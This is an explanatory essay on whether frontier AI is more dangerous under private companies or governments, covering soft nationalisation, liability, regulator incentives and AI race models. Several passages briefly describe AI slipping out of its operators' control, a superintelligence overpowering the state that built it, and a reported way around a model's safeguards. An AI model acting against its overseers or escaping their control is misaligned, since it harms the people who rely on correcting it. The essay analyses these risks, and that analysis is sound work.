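# Is Powerful AI More Dangerous in Private or Government Hands?

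## The question and the arrangements being compared

Private companies build most frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others in the United States, as well as several firms in China. Governments buy these systems and write rules for them, and in 2026 the US government also began to decide who may use some of them. People disagree about whether companies or governments make the technology more dangerous. Some fear unelected founders and investors, while others fear officials, police forces and armies because they already have the power to compel people.

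At the start of March 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a debate on whether "a democratically elected government or unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI, as David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute recounts in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. The Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was renegotiating its own terms. Altman leaned towards the government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he was "terrified" of a world where AI companies act as if they outranked the government. Wroe also quotes his view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human mental work, might be better as a government project. Wroe expects some cynicism about this, since OpenAI had just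 signed a defence contract, but he agrees on the main point: companies exist to sell products and reward investors, while a democratic state answers to all its people.

Libertarians start from the opposite suspicion. Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State* complains that AI experts warn of "bad actors" but never name the state, which it says has the worst record. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that the same call for central management has greeted every major technology. From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI away from "oligarchs". The economist Daron Acemoglu's view, in Project Syndicate's *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong*, suits a comparison better than any of these. He argues that what matters is who controls a technology,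 what they want from it and which rules bind them.

### Holders and their roles

The holder of an AI system is whoever decides how to build and use it. "Government", one of the two holders that Altman's choice seems to offer, covers several jobs that different people do.

A government can be a legislator, regulator, operator or owner of AI. As legislators, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft from mid-2026 would set federal rules and temporarily override some state ones. A regulator sets and enforces rules for AI that others build or use. A state operator, such as an army, a police force or a benefits agency, runs AI itself. The US National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize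 AI Labs?* discusses. An owner holds some or all of a company's shares, as the US government now does with the chipmaker Intel. Voters choose only a few of the people in these roles, and the analysts and officers who would work with the systems daily are appointed.

The jobs also conflict. A state with shares in an AI company has a reason to treat it leniently, and Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that no government can credibly be a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once without firewalls between the offices. The problem arises even in testing. In November 2026, sources told the Associated Press that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, supposedly an independent division, were reporting informally to the White House (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

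The private side also includes several groups. Scientists and engineers build the systems and have the closest view of how they fail. Founders and executives decide what to train and when to release it, with money from investors who expect a return. The term "private technologists" covers all of them, but writers often fail to distinguish between them. The Mises Wire article lists Elon Musk, who owns AI companies, beside the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and then faults "AI scientists" as a class for their political naivety. A scientist with no seat on the board has one strong source of influence, the ability to refuse work or leave. This influence matters in both countries that The Cairo Review examines. A staff revolt against defence work could push Washington towards compulsion, and a Chinese laboratory that lost its best researchers after a state takeover could fall behind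 even with privileged access to state computers.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, further complicate the comparison between private and government control. Amazon Web Services reportedly alerted US officials in 2026 to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the government then restricted access to it. The Cairo Review concludes that laboratories, cloud firms and governments may end up sharing control over releases. The private and public sectors were also never fully separate, since US public agencies paid for much of the early research on neural networks, which all the major laboratories rely on.

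### Three meanings of "command and control"

Much of the fear of state-held AI is about command-and-control use, in which a state uses AI to direct, monitor or police people and the economy. Examples include a police force using software to rank citizens by how likely they are to commit a crime, and a ministry using an algorithm to set production quotas.

Two established terms sound almost the same as "command-and-control use". Economists use "command-and-control regulation" for rules that prescribe a method, such as requiring a factory to fit a particular filter instead of charging it for every tonne it emits. The equivalent for AI would be a requirement to run a named test before release, or to keep a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) on a certain kind of server. Such a rule may be clumsy or expensive, but a state can enforce it without running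 any AI or monitoring any citizen. In armed forces, "command and control" means the authority and communications a commander uses to direct units. An army that puts AI into that system is a state operator, and its activity becomes command-and-control use when it uses the system against a civilian population.

### Four arrangements

Between a free market in AI and a government laboratory lies a long scale, and four points on it are enough for a comparison.

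Lightly regulated companies are at one end of the range. They decide what to train, when to release it and whom to sell it to. They must still follow ordinary law on contracts, fraud and competition, and they may also make voluntary promises. Wroe thinks this works for most products. He doubts it will work for AI because a system that writes code may help build its own successor, so a small lead could grow until no rival can close it.

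Regulated companies also stay private and choose their own products, but they must follow a law on AI, and a regulator or court can punish violations or stop a release. The strictest version would be licensing like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before anyone may sell it.

Under soft nationalisation, the shares stay largely in private hands while the government gains influence. The essay *Soft Nationalization* defines it as a process in which a government uses one policy lever after another until it has the control it wants. Kalash's list of levers includes subsidies, dependence on public contracts, export controls, the allocation of computing power, national-security vetoes and equity stakes, an idea that Fortune (2026) traces to both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders. The Cairo Review describes the American version in three stages. First,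 the government demands visibility through reports and model evaluations. Then it requires its permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, it becomes part of operations, with classified development and priority access to hardware. The government may not even need legal measures to gain influence. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* imagines a couple of officials who visit each laboratory, ask to follow its progress, and remark that nobody wants the circus of getting Congress involved.

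The far end of the range is a state-run project, in which the government either takes over a company outright ("hard" nationalisation) or replaces the competing developers with a single national or allied effort. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes a mild form, in which companies that fail financially become national laboratories under democratic control. The Cairo Review predicts hard nationalisation in the United States only after a crisis or after every softer measure has fallen short, partly because a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

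The line between regulation and soft nationalisation is hard to draw, and *Soft Nationalization* acknowledges that it will become hazy. Kalash's safeguards suggest a workable test. Under regulation, independent regulators and courts enforce general laws against every firm alike. When officials instead decide case by case, through contracts, shares or private requests, the arrangement has moved towards soft nationalisation, even if no shares have changed hands.

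By that test the United States is hard to place. On paper it sits near the light end. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary channel through which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* stresses a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Within weeks the administration went further in practice. It cut off public access to Fable 5 for a time and then apparently had OpenAI confine its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of US companies, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recounts. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July officials were dictating which companies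 could use new models from OpenAI and Fable 5's developer. The administration finished a fuller review framework in August but did not publish the text, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the system voluntary in name only. Altman seems to support that view when he says the review of OpenAI's Astra model was voluntary, "But we of course did it", in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

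Other parts of American policy remain light. In September, six companies signed a safety accord with the White House, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects more scrutiny from the new Congress. For the few most capable models, though, the country has moved well into soft nationalisation, through an unpublished framework that firms dare not decline rather than through general law.

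China also has private developers. The Cairo Review describes the Chinese arrangement as "state steering", in which the authorities shape what firms do through model registration, data rules, public procurement and the supply of computing power, and so have little need to seize anything. It warns against the common American belief that Beijing has nationalised these firms in all but name. The state still has real control, and the James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group, points out that the government can veto both the AI products its citizens use and the content those products may produce. The European Union comes closest to the regulated-company model. LawAI calls its AI Act the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically to govern AI, and a separate directive makes producers liable for harm from defective software without proof of fault. Public money also funds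 large computing centres, which the EU calls AI factories, a modest form of state participation.

### What "more dangerous" means

One arrangement is more dangerous than another if it makes harm more likely, more severe, or harder to undo. The comparison has to cover whole arrangements because a state laboratory that replaced ten companies could be more reckless than any one of them and still leave the world safer.

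*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) ranks harms by severity. Individual and local harms, such as a car crash or a biased lending system, stay contained. Catastrophic harms reach roughly a tenth of the world's population, but societies eventually recover. Existential harms are those from which humanity could never regain its full potential: extinction, or a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. The top of this scale combines size with permanence, but separating them helps when comparing companies with states. A police state in one mid-sized country would affect far less than a tenth of humanity, yet AI might help it last for generations.

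An invented example shows how much permanence can matter. Suppose one arrangement has a 20 per cent chance each year of a harm that does 10 units of damage and that people repair within the year. Its expected damage is 2 units a year. Suppose another has only a 1 per cent chance each year of a harm, but this one does 10 units of damage in the year it occurs and in every year afterwards. Its expected damage in the first year is 0.1 units, a twentieth of the other's. By year *n*, the lasting harm has occurred with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so the expected damage for that year is 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) units. This passes 2 in the twenty-third year and keeps rising towards 10. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for companies or governments, but the example shows why a good record over a few years is weak evidence of safety when the possible harm is permanent.

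This comparison covers four harms. The first is accident and loss of control, in which AI fails or acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. The second is oppression, the deliberate use of AI against people who have no effective way to resist. The third is a seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI to take over a state illegitimately. The fourth is benefits forgone, meaning the cures, income and knowledge that people miss because a holder blocked, delayed or hoarded the technology. Grey and Segerie's catalogue of risks omits forgone benefits because it covers only what AI might do wrong. Omitting them here would bias the comparison towards whichever holder builds least.

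A single ranking of holders may not hold for all four, because the same feature can lower one danger and raise another. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that government control could sharply reduce the number of groups with dangerous systems, and so the chances of a reckless release or malicious use. But it would also concentrate power in a few human hands, and it could turn a race between companies into one between states with a history of mutual distrust, tempting each to deploy before its systems were safe. Government control could therefore raise or lower the risk of accidents, while a state monopoly looks worse for the risk of a seizure of power. The Cairo Review also warns that a nationalised laboratory could lose talent and slow down, which would be a loss for patients and workers, though someone worried mainly about accidents might see it as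 a gain.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still rank the holders differently, because one fears an AI that no one can control and the other fears a dictator. The ranking also depends on the country. Wroe's claim that governments are accountable to the people covers only democratic states. The Cairo Review sees opposite weaknesses in the two leading powers: the Chinese government may stifle its companies by steering them too heavily, while the US government may leave its companies alone until a crisis forces it to step in with rushed and legally improvised measures.

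## What profit and politics reward

Company executives, politicians and officials seldom want an accident or an injustice, but they may cause one if they gain from a decision that harms other people. Economists use the word externality for a harm or benefit that a decision brings to someone other than the person who made it. Companies and governments produce externalities for different reasons. A company needs revenue and investors, a politician needs votes, and an official needs a budget and a record free of scandal.

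### Why a company may underspend on safety

If a company releases a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals, it keeps the subscription income while patients and hospitals bear most of the damage. Liability law exists partly to correct this. If courts make a company pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

The correction fails when the harm exceeds what the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Such a person is "judgment proof", meaning unable to pay the full amount a court awards. In Shavell's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear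 plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, which it might not do if it had to pay for all of the damage. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company. Suppose a safety measure costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Society's expected loss falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the measure is worth $1 billion, more than three times its cost. But a company with $10 billion in assets can lose only $10 billion. Its expected loss falls by just $100 million, from $200 million to $100 million, so it declines to spend the $300 million. A company would need $30 billion in assets for the measure to pay for itself.

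The incentive to take care also depends on the legal rule. The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care pays nothing. Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive, because care removes the liability instead of only making it less likely. If a court would treat the $300 million measure as proper care, a company that skips it faces an expected loss of 2 per cent of its assets, and one that adopts it faces none. The measure then pays for itself once a company has $15 billion in assets, instead of $30 billion, so the company with $10 billion would still decline it.

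Wealth solves the problem only if victims can win in court. If they won half the time under strict liability, a company would need $60 billion before the measure was worth buying. If they won less than 30 per cent of the time, no company would buy it, however rich. This is a worry with AI because it is hard to prove that a particular system caused a particular loss. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes both difficulties in the small market for automated legal help, where a start-up can serve thousands of people while owning very little, and often limits its liability by contract.

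How many frontier developers are judgment proof? Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster. Trout works for an AI insurer, and the figures for the start-ups date from 2025. By September 2026 Anthropic had put together two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

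Trout was surprised to conclude that the fight for market share, the overconfidence of founders, and the benefit rivals get from safety research that one firm pays for all distort the industry more than companies' lack of assets to pay for damage. That conclusion depends on the $20 billion test. Trout chose the sum because insurers could cover it, not as a forecast of the damage. No company owns enough to pay for a $10 trillion disaster, and no court would exist after an extinction to order payment.

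### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol shows what can happen when nobody makes a company pay for safety it could afford. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Ethanol also reduced knocking, but it was a common substance and unlikely to yield a profitable patent. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed a company to sell the lead additive in 1924, and that autumn five workers at a Standard Oil plant died of lead poisoning. Sales paused, then resumed after a committee of the US Public Health Service found no good grounds for a ban. The committee asked for further public research, but the industry funded most of the research for the next few decades.

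The companies earned money on every gallon of leaded gasoline, while the exhaust harmed the people who breathed it, especially children, because even low doses of lead damage their brains. No family could trace a child's lower test scores to one refinery. General Motors was among the richest companies in the world and could have paid damages, but the harm was spread too thinly for anyone to hold it liable.

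The case of leaded petrol also counts against governments. American officials had the power to ban it in the 1920s but began to force it out only in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet clean-air rules. They finally banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Public ownership did not remove the temptation to let other people bear the harm. Algeria, where state-owned companies refine and sell petrol, was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

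### What can hold a company back

Defenders of private development reply that firms have other reasons to be careful, such as protecting their reputation. A company whose chatbot gives users bad advice will lose customers, and Trout accepts that markets deter accidents of this kind fairly well. Markets do less to deter accidents that harm people who never bought the product. An accident can also damage a whole industry, as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did in 1979. Each firm then bears only part of the loss its carelessness causes, and its competitors bear some of the rest, which is another externality.

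Anthropic has tested the argument from reputation more openly than most companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which firms compete to be safe. By September 2026 he had decided that this was not enough, though he had every reason to advertise the strategy's success. He wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and that developers had to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could catch up.

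In principle, insurance is a better answer to the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the company with $10 billion in assets must also carry $20 billion of cover. If its insurer can check whether it has adopted the safety measure, the premium should fall by 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $200 million. The company also saves the $100 million in expected losses on its own assets, so its total saving is $300 million, which equals the cost of the measure.

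Few companies would buy that much cover by choice. In Shavell's simple example, someone with $30,000 who bought a $100,000 policy would spend seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses they would never have had to bear. If the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is, cover may even make the customer more careless. Trout adds that ordinary business policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves much of the worst damage from AI uninsured. The proposed remedy is compulsory insurance for catastrophes, preferably through a specialist insurer that the developers own together. Shavell (2005) examined another remedy, which is to require a minimum level of assets of anyone who carries on a dangerous activity. Applied to AI, such a rule would keep out reckless small firms, but it would also protect the largest firms from competition.

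These remedies all need a public body to impose and enforce them, so the incentives of that body matter as well.

### Why a regulator may prefer delay

A regulator who approves a harmful product will soon see its victims on television and may have to explain the decision to a legislature. A regulator who delays a good product also harms people, but they rarely know it. Someone dying of heart disease, for example, is unlikely to know that a drug that could have helped would have reached the market a year earlier without the delay.

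Suppose a regulator is considering a new heart drug. There is a 10 per cent chance that the drug has a hidden defect that would kill 1,000 people before anyone withdrew it, and a 90 per cent chance that it is sound and would save 2,000 lives in its first year. Another year of trials would reveal any defect. Approving the drug now would lead to an expected 100 deaths, while waiting would lead to 1,800, so approval is far better for the public. But suppose the regulator takes the blame for every death the drug causes and for only one in a hundred of the deaths that delay causes. It then expects blame for 100 deaths if it approves the drug and for 18 if it waits, so it waits.

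The firm in the earlier example spends too little on safety because it bears only a tenth of the harm from a disaster. The regulator bears only a hundredth of the losses from waiting, so it spends too much on safety.

The history of drug approval supports both sides. Thalidomide went on sale as a sedative in West Germany in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. About 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence despite repeated pressure to approve the drug. Because of her delay, the country had only a few cases. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962, and Congress passed a law the same year that required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

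Critics soon complained about the harm this caution did. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the flow of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers attributed part of the fall to a shortage of new discoveries. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. They could do this because, unusually, they were organised and knew that delay might kill them. In 1992 the agency introduced a faster route for drugs against serious diseases, and Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. Reviews then became much quicker.

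The bias toward delay weakens when the people harmed by delay can make themselves heard, and it can even reverse. In 2021, after patients' groups had campaigned for the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, the FDA approved it although its outside advisers had overwhelmingly found the evidence inadequate.

AI differs from heart drugs in that the companies that lose from delay are rich, well known and in constant contact with officials. A regulator of AI will therefore hear a great deal about the harm done by waiting, perhaps too much if the industry comes to sway its decisions. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has mocked Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

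The possible damage is also larger. If the hidden defect in the example killed 100,000 people instead of 1,000, approval would cause 10,000 expected deaths, while waiting would still cause 1,800. The regulator would delay for the same selfish reason as before, but this time the public would benefit. So a bias toward delay, though harmful with ordinary products, may be useful with the few systems that could cause a catastrophe.

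### Budgets, elections and short terms

Public choice theory extends this reasoning to the whole of government, studying politicians and officials as people who pursue their own interests, much as economists study shoppers and managers. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the approach in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They claimed only that taking a public job does not make people better, not that officials are worse than other people.

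In 1971 William Niskanen argued that the heads of public agencies seek larger budgets because these bring them pay, staff and prestige, and that legislators find it hard to judge what an agency's work ought to cost. On this view, a police force or an army would tend to overstate the threats that justify a new AI system and would seldom volunteer to give one up. Later critics doubted that officials care so much about size. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior civil servants would often rather have interesting work and a small, influential office than manage a vast budget. Niskanen's theory is more useful for identifying the temptations officials face than for predicting what any given agency will do.

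Elections also weaken leaders' incentive to prevent disasters, because prevention is hard to see. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward a president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year has about a 4 per cent chance of happening within a four-year term, so a leader who pays to prevent it will most likely leave office with nothing to show for the money. Company managers face quarterly results and can be just as short-sighted, though a founder who keeps a large shareholding has some reason to look further ahead.

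A government that runs an AI system may gain a good deal from the harm it does, while one that only regulates AI gains little. A ruling party that can search citizens' messages learns what the opposition is planning. A benefits agency that wrongly stops payments can report a saving that year, while claimants go without the money. A police force whose software flags innocent people can still report more arrests. People who dislike their police force would also have to move to get a different one, whereas customers of a bad company can switch to a competitor.

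A state can raise taxes to pay a $100 billion bill, so it is much less likely than a company to be judgment proof. But taxpayers would pay that bill, and the minister who turned down the $300 million safety measure would normally pay none of it, so a state that can afford to compensate victims can still be careless.

Voters ought to punish such conduct, but they may not when the victims are few or disliked. Suppose a system wrongly harasses 2 per cent of voters, and another 10 per cent think better of the government for looking tough. If every victim switches to the opposition and only a third of those who approve switch to the government, the government gains more votes than it loses. All these votes count equally, even if the victims lost their homes and the new supporters only feel a little safer.

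In 1942, for example, the United States government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and confined them in camps. Most were American citizens. Polls showed wide public support, and President Roosevelt won re-election in 1944. Congress apologised and paid compensation in 1988, by which time many of the victims had died and voters could no longer punish the people responsible.

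Public choice theory can make government look worse than it is. Kelsey had nothing to gain from a quarrel with a drug company, but she held out because she thought the evidence was poor. Doctors, engineers, military lawyers and statisticians in public service learned professional standards before they took the job, and their colleagues will think less of them if they break those standards. These standards protect the public best where officials are hard to fire.

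Elections also work well against some harms. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had occurred in a functioning democracy with a fairly free press, because no government could expect to win re-election after one. He added that democratic India had done much less about everyday hunger, which killed people without making news. An AI disaster that struck everyone at once would resemble a famine, but a faulty system that quietly wronged a minority for years would be more like everyday hunger, and the case for trusting elections to correct it is weak.

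### A model of a race

Competition can make companies and governments less careful than any of them would like to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how this happens.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

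A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team also runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

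*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
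|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. A higher *μ* lowers it, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Extra teams can lower the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team seldom wins in a crowded field.

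In the simplest case, the risk depends on *en*, the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Ten companies with an enmity of 0.2 and two states with an enmity of 1 both give *en* = 2, and with *μ* at 1 both face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Merging a country's companies into one state project therefore makes the world safer only if enmity rises by a smaller factor than the number of teams falls. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Such feelings are easier to imagine between hostile governments than between companies whose engineers change employers every few years.

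These percentages are not forecasts. They come from a model in which teams choose once, cannot react to each other's progress, and face no customers or courts, and in which the first to finish takes everything. The disaster also hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk instead falls only on the player who skips safety procedures, which gives each player a stronger private reason for care. Models with a shared disaster can also have worse outcomes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players keep racing however large the catastrophe becomes.

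*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to permanently stop scaling up a technology. Scaling up raises each firm's profits but also the chance of a disaster that ends all profits for both. When the danger is low, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does too. If each firm can see immediately that its rival has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens when each firm strongly suspects that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop.

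This is compatible with the finding that knowledge is dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues study what happens when teams learn who is ahead, while Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when firms can confirm that a rival has quit. A sensible policy might therefore keep technical progress confidential while letting inspectors verify a pause. The inspectors would also need to be quick. Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of trust, slightly better monitoring can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

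### Do companies or states race harder?

Companies race for customers and investment, though their leaders have said they would rather not. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

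States may have more at stake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. Supporters assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would therefore be a terrible idea.

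"The Manhattan Trap" argues that the military advantage that might motivate the United States to race for superintelligence also makes the race dangerous, for three reasons. First, if superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has grounds to attack American data centres before the project is finished. Second, a system that could overpower any army would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it, and a race would leave little time to learn how to control it. Third, even if everything went to plan, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

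A state might still race out of fear. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will take the 10 per cent risk. A government that expects defeat to end the nation will accept much greater danger than a company, whose staff will find other jobs if it loses the race and goes bankrupt.

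*The Manhattan Trap* argues that there is a way out because the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with made-up payoffs in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

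That answer depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival wouldn't race, and if it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who believe they can control a superintelligence and survive the attempt to stop them will put the figure high. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for putting it low, but their argument will persuade only leaders who share their view of the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing serves a nation's own interests.

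One advantage of having powerful AI in company hands is that governments can order all the companies under them to slow down at once and punish any that cheat. No one has that power over the United States and China, which would have to verify each other's restraint. But governments have so far made little use of this power over companies, and competition law can even hinder companies that try to restrain themselves.

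On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the four firms broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together, and that this would give paying customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

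The plaintiffs object to private agreements between rivals to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their concern is serious, because a cartel could use safety as an excuse to hold back products and protect its members' profits. Karpf agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei called for a slower pace, and doubts that the industry should police itself. In the racing models, however, one firm slowing down alone may achieve little. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies can't privately agree to slow down together, even though that would help more.

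Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman thought the work could begin without one. Neither found much support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and wanted American laboratories to stay ahead of China. The government was therefore urging the companies on, although it was best placed to end the race between them.

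*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* reports that in 2025 policymakers in Washington often assumed that AI companies had their systems under control, while people in the companies assumed that regulation would fix whatever they could not. By late 2026 company leaders had at least begun to say what they wanted from the state. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over the work of improving itself. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to slow the pace.

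## One decision-maker or many

Honest and public-spirited people still make mistakes, and the damage depends partly on how many of them can act without anyone else's agreement. Private development usually divides decisions among several companies, while state control usually concentrates them in one body. But a company can win a monopoly, and a government can let its own agencies compete, as the United States did in the 1950s when its army and air force built rival intermediate-range missiles. The case for having many decision-makers therefore only partly supports private development.

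### Hayek's knowledge problem

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that no board could ever have that information. A single mind that knew every resource and want could work out the best use of the resources by logic alone, but in reality each person knows only a few of the facts.

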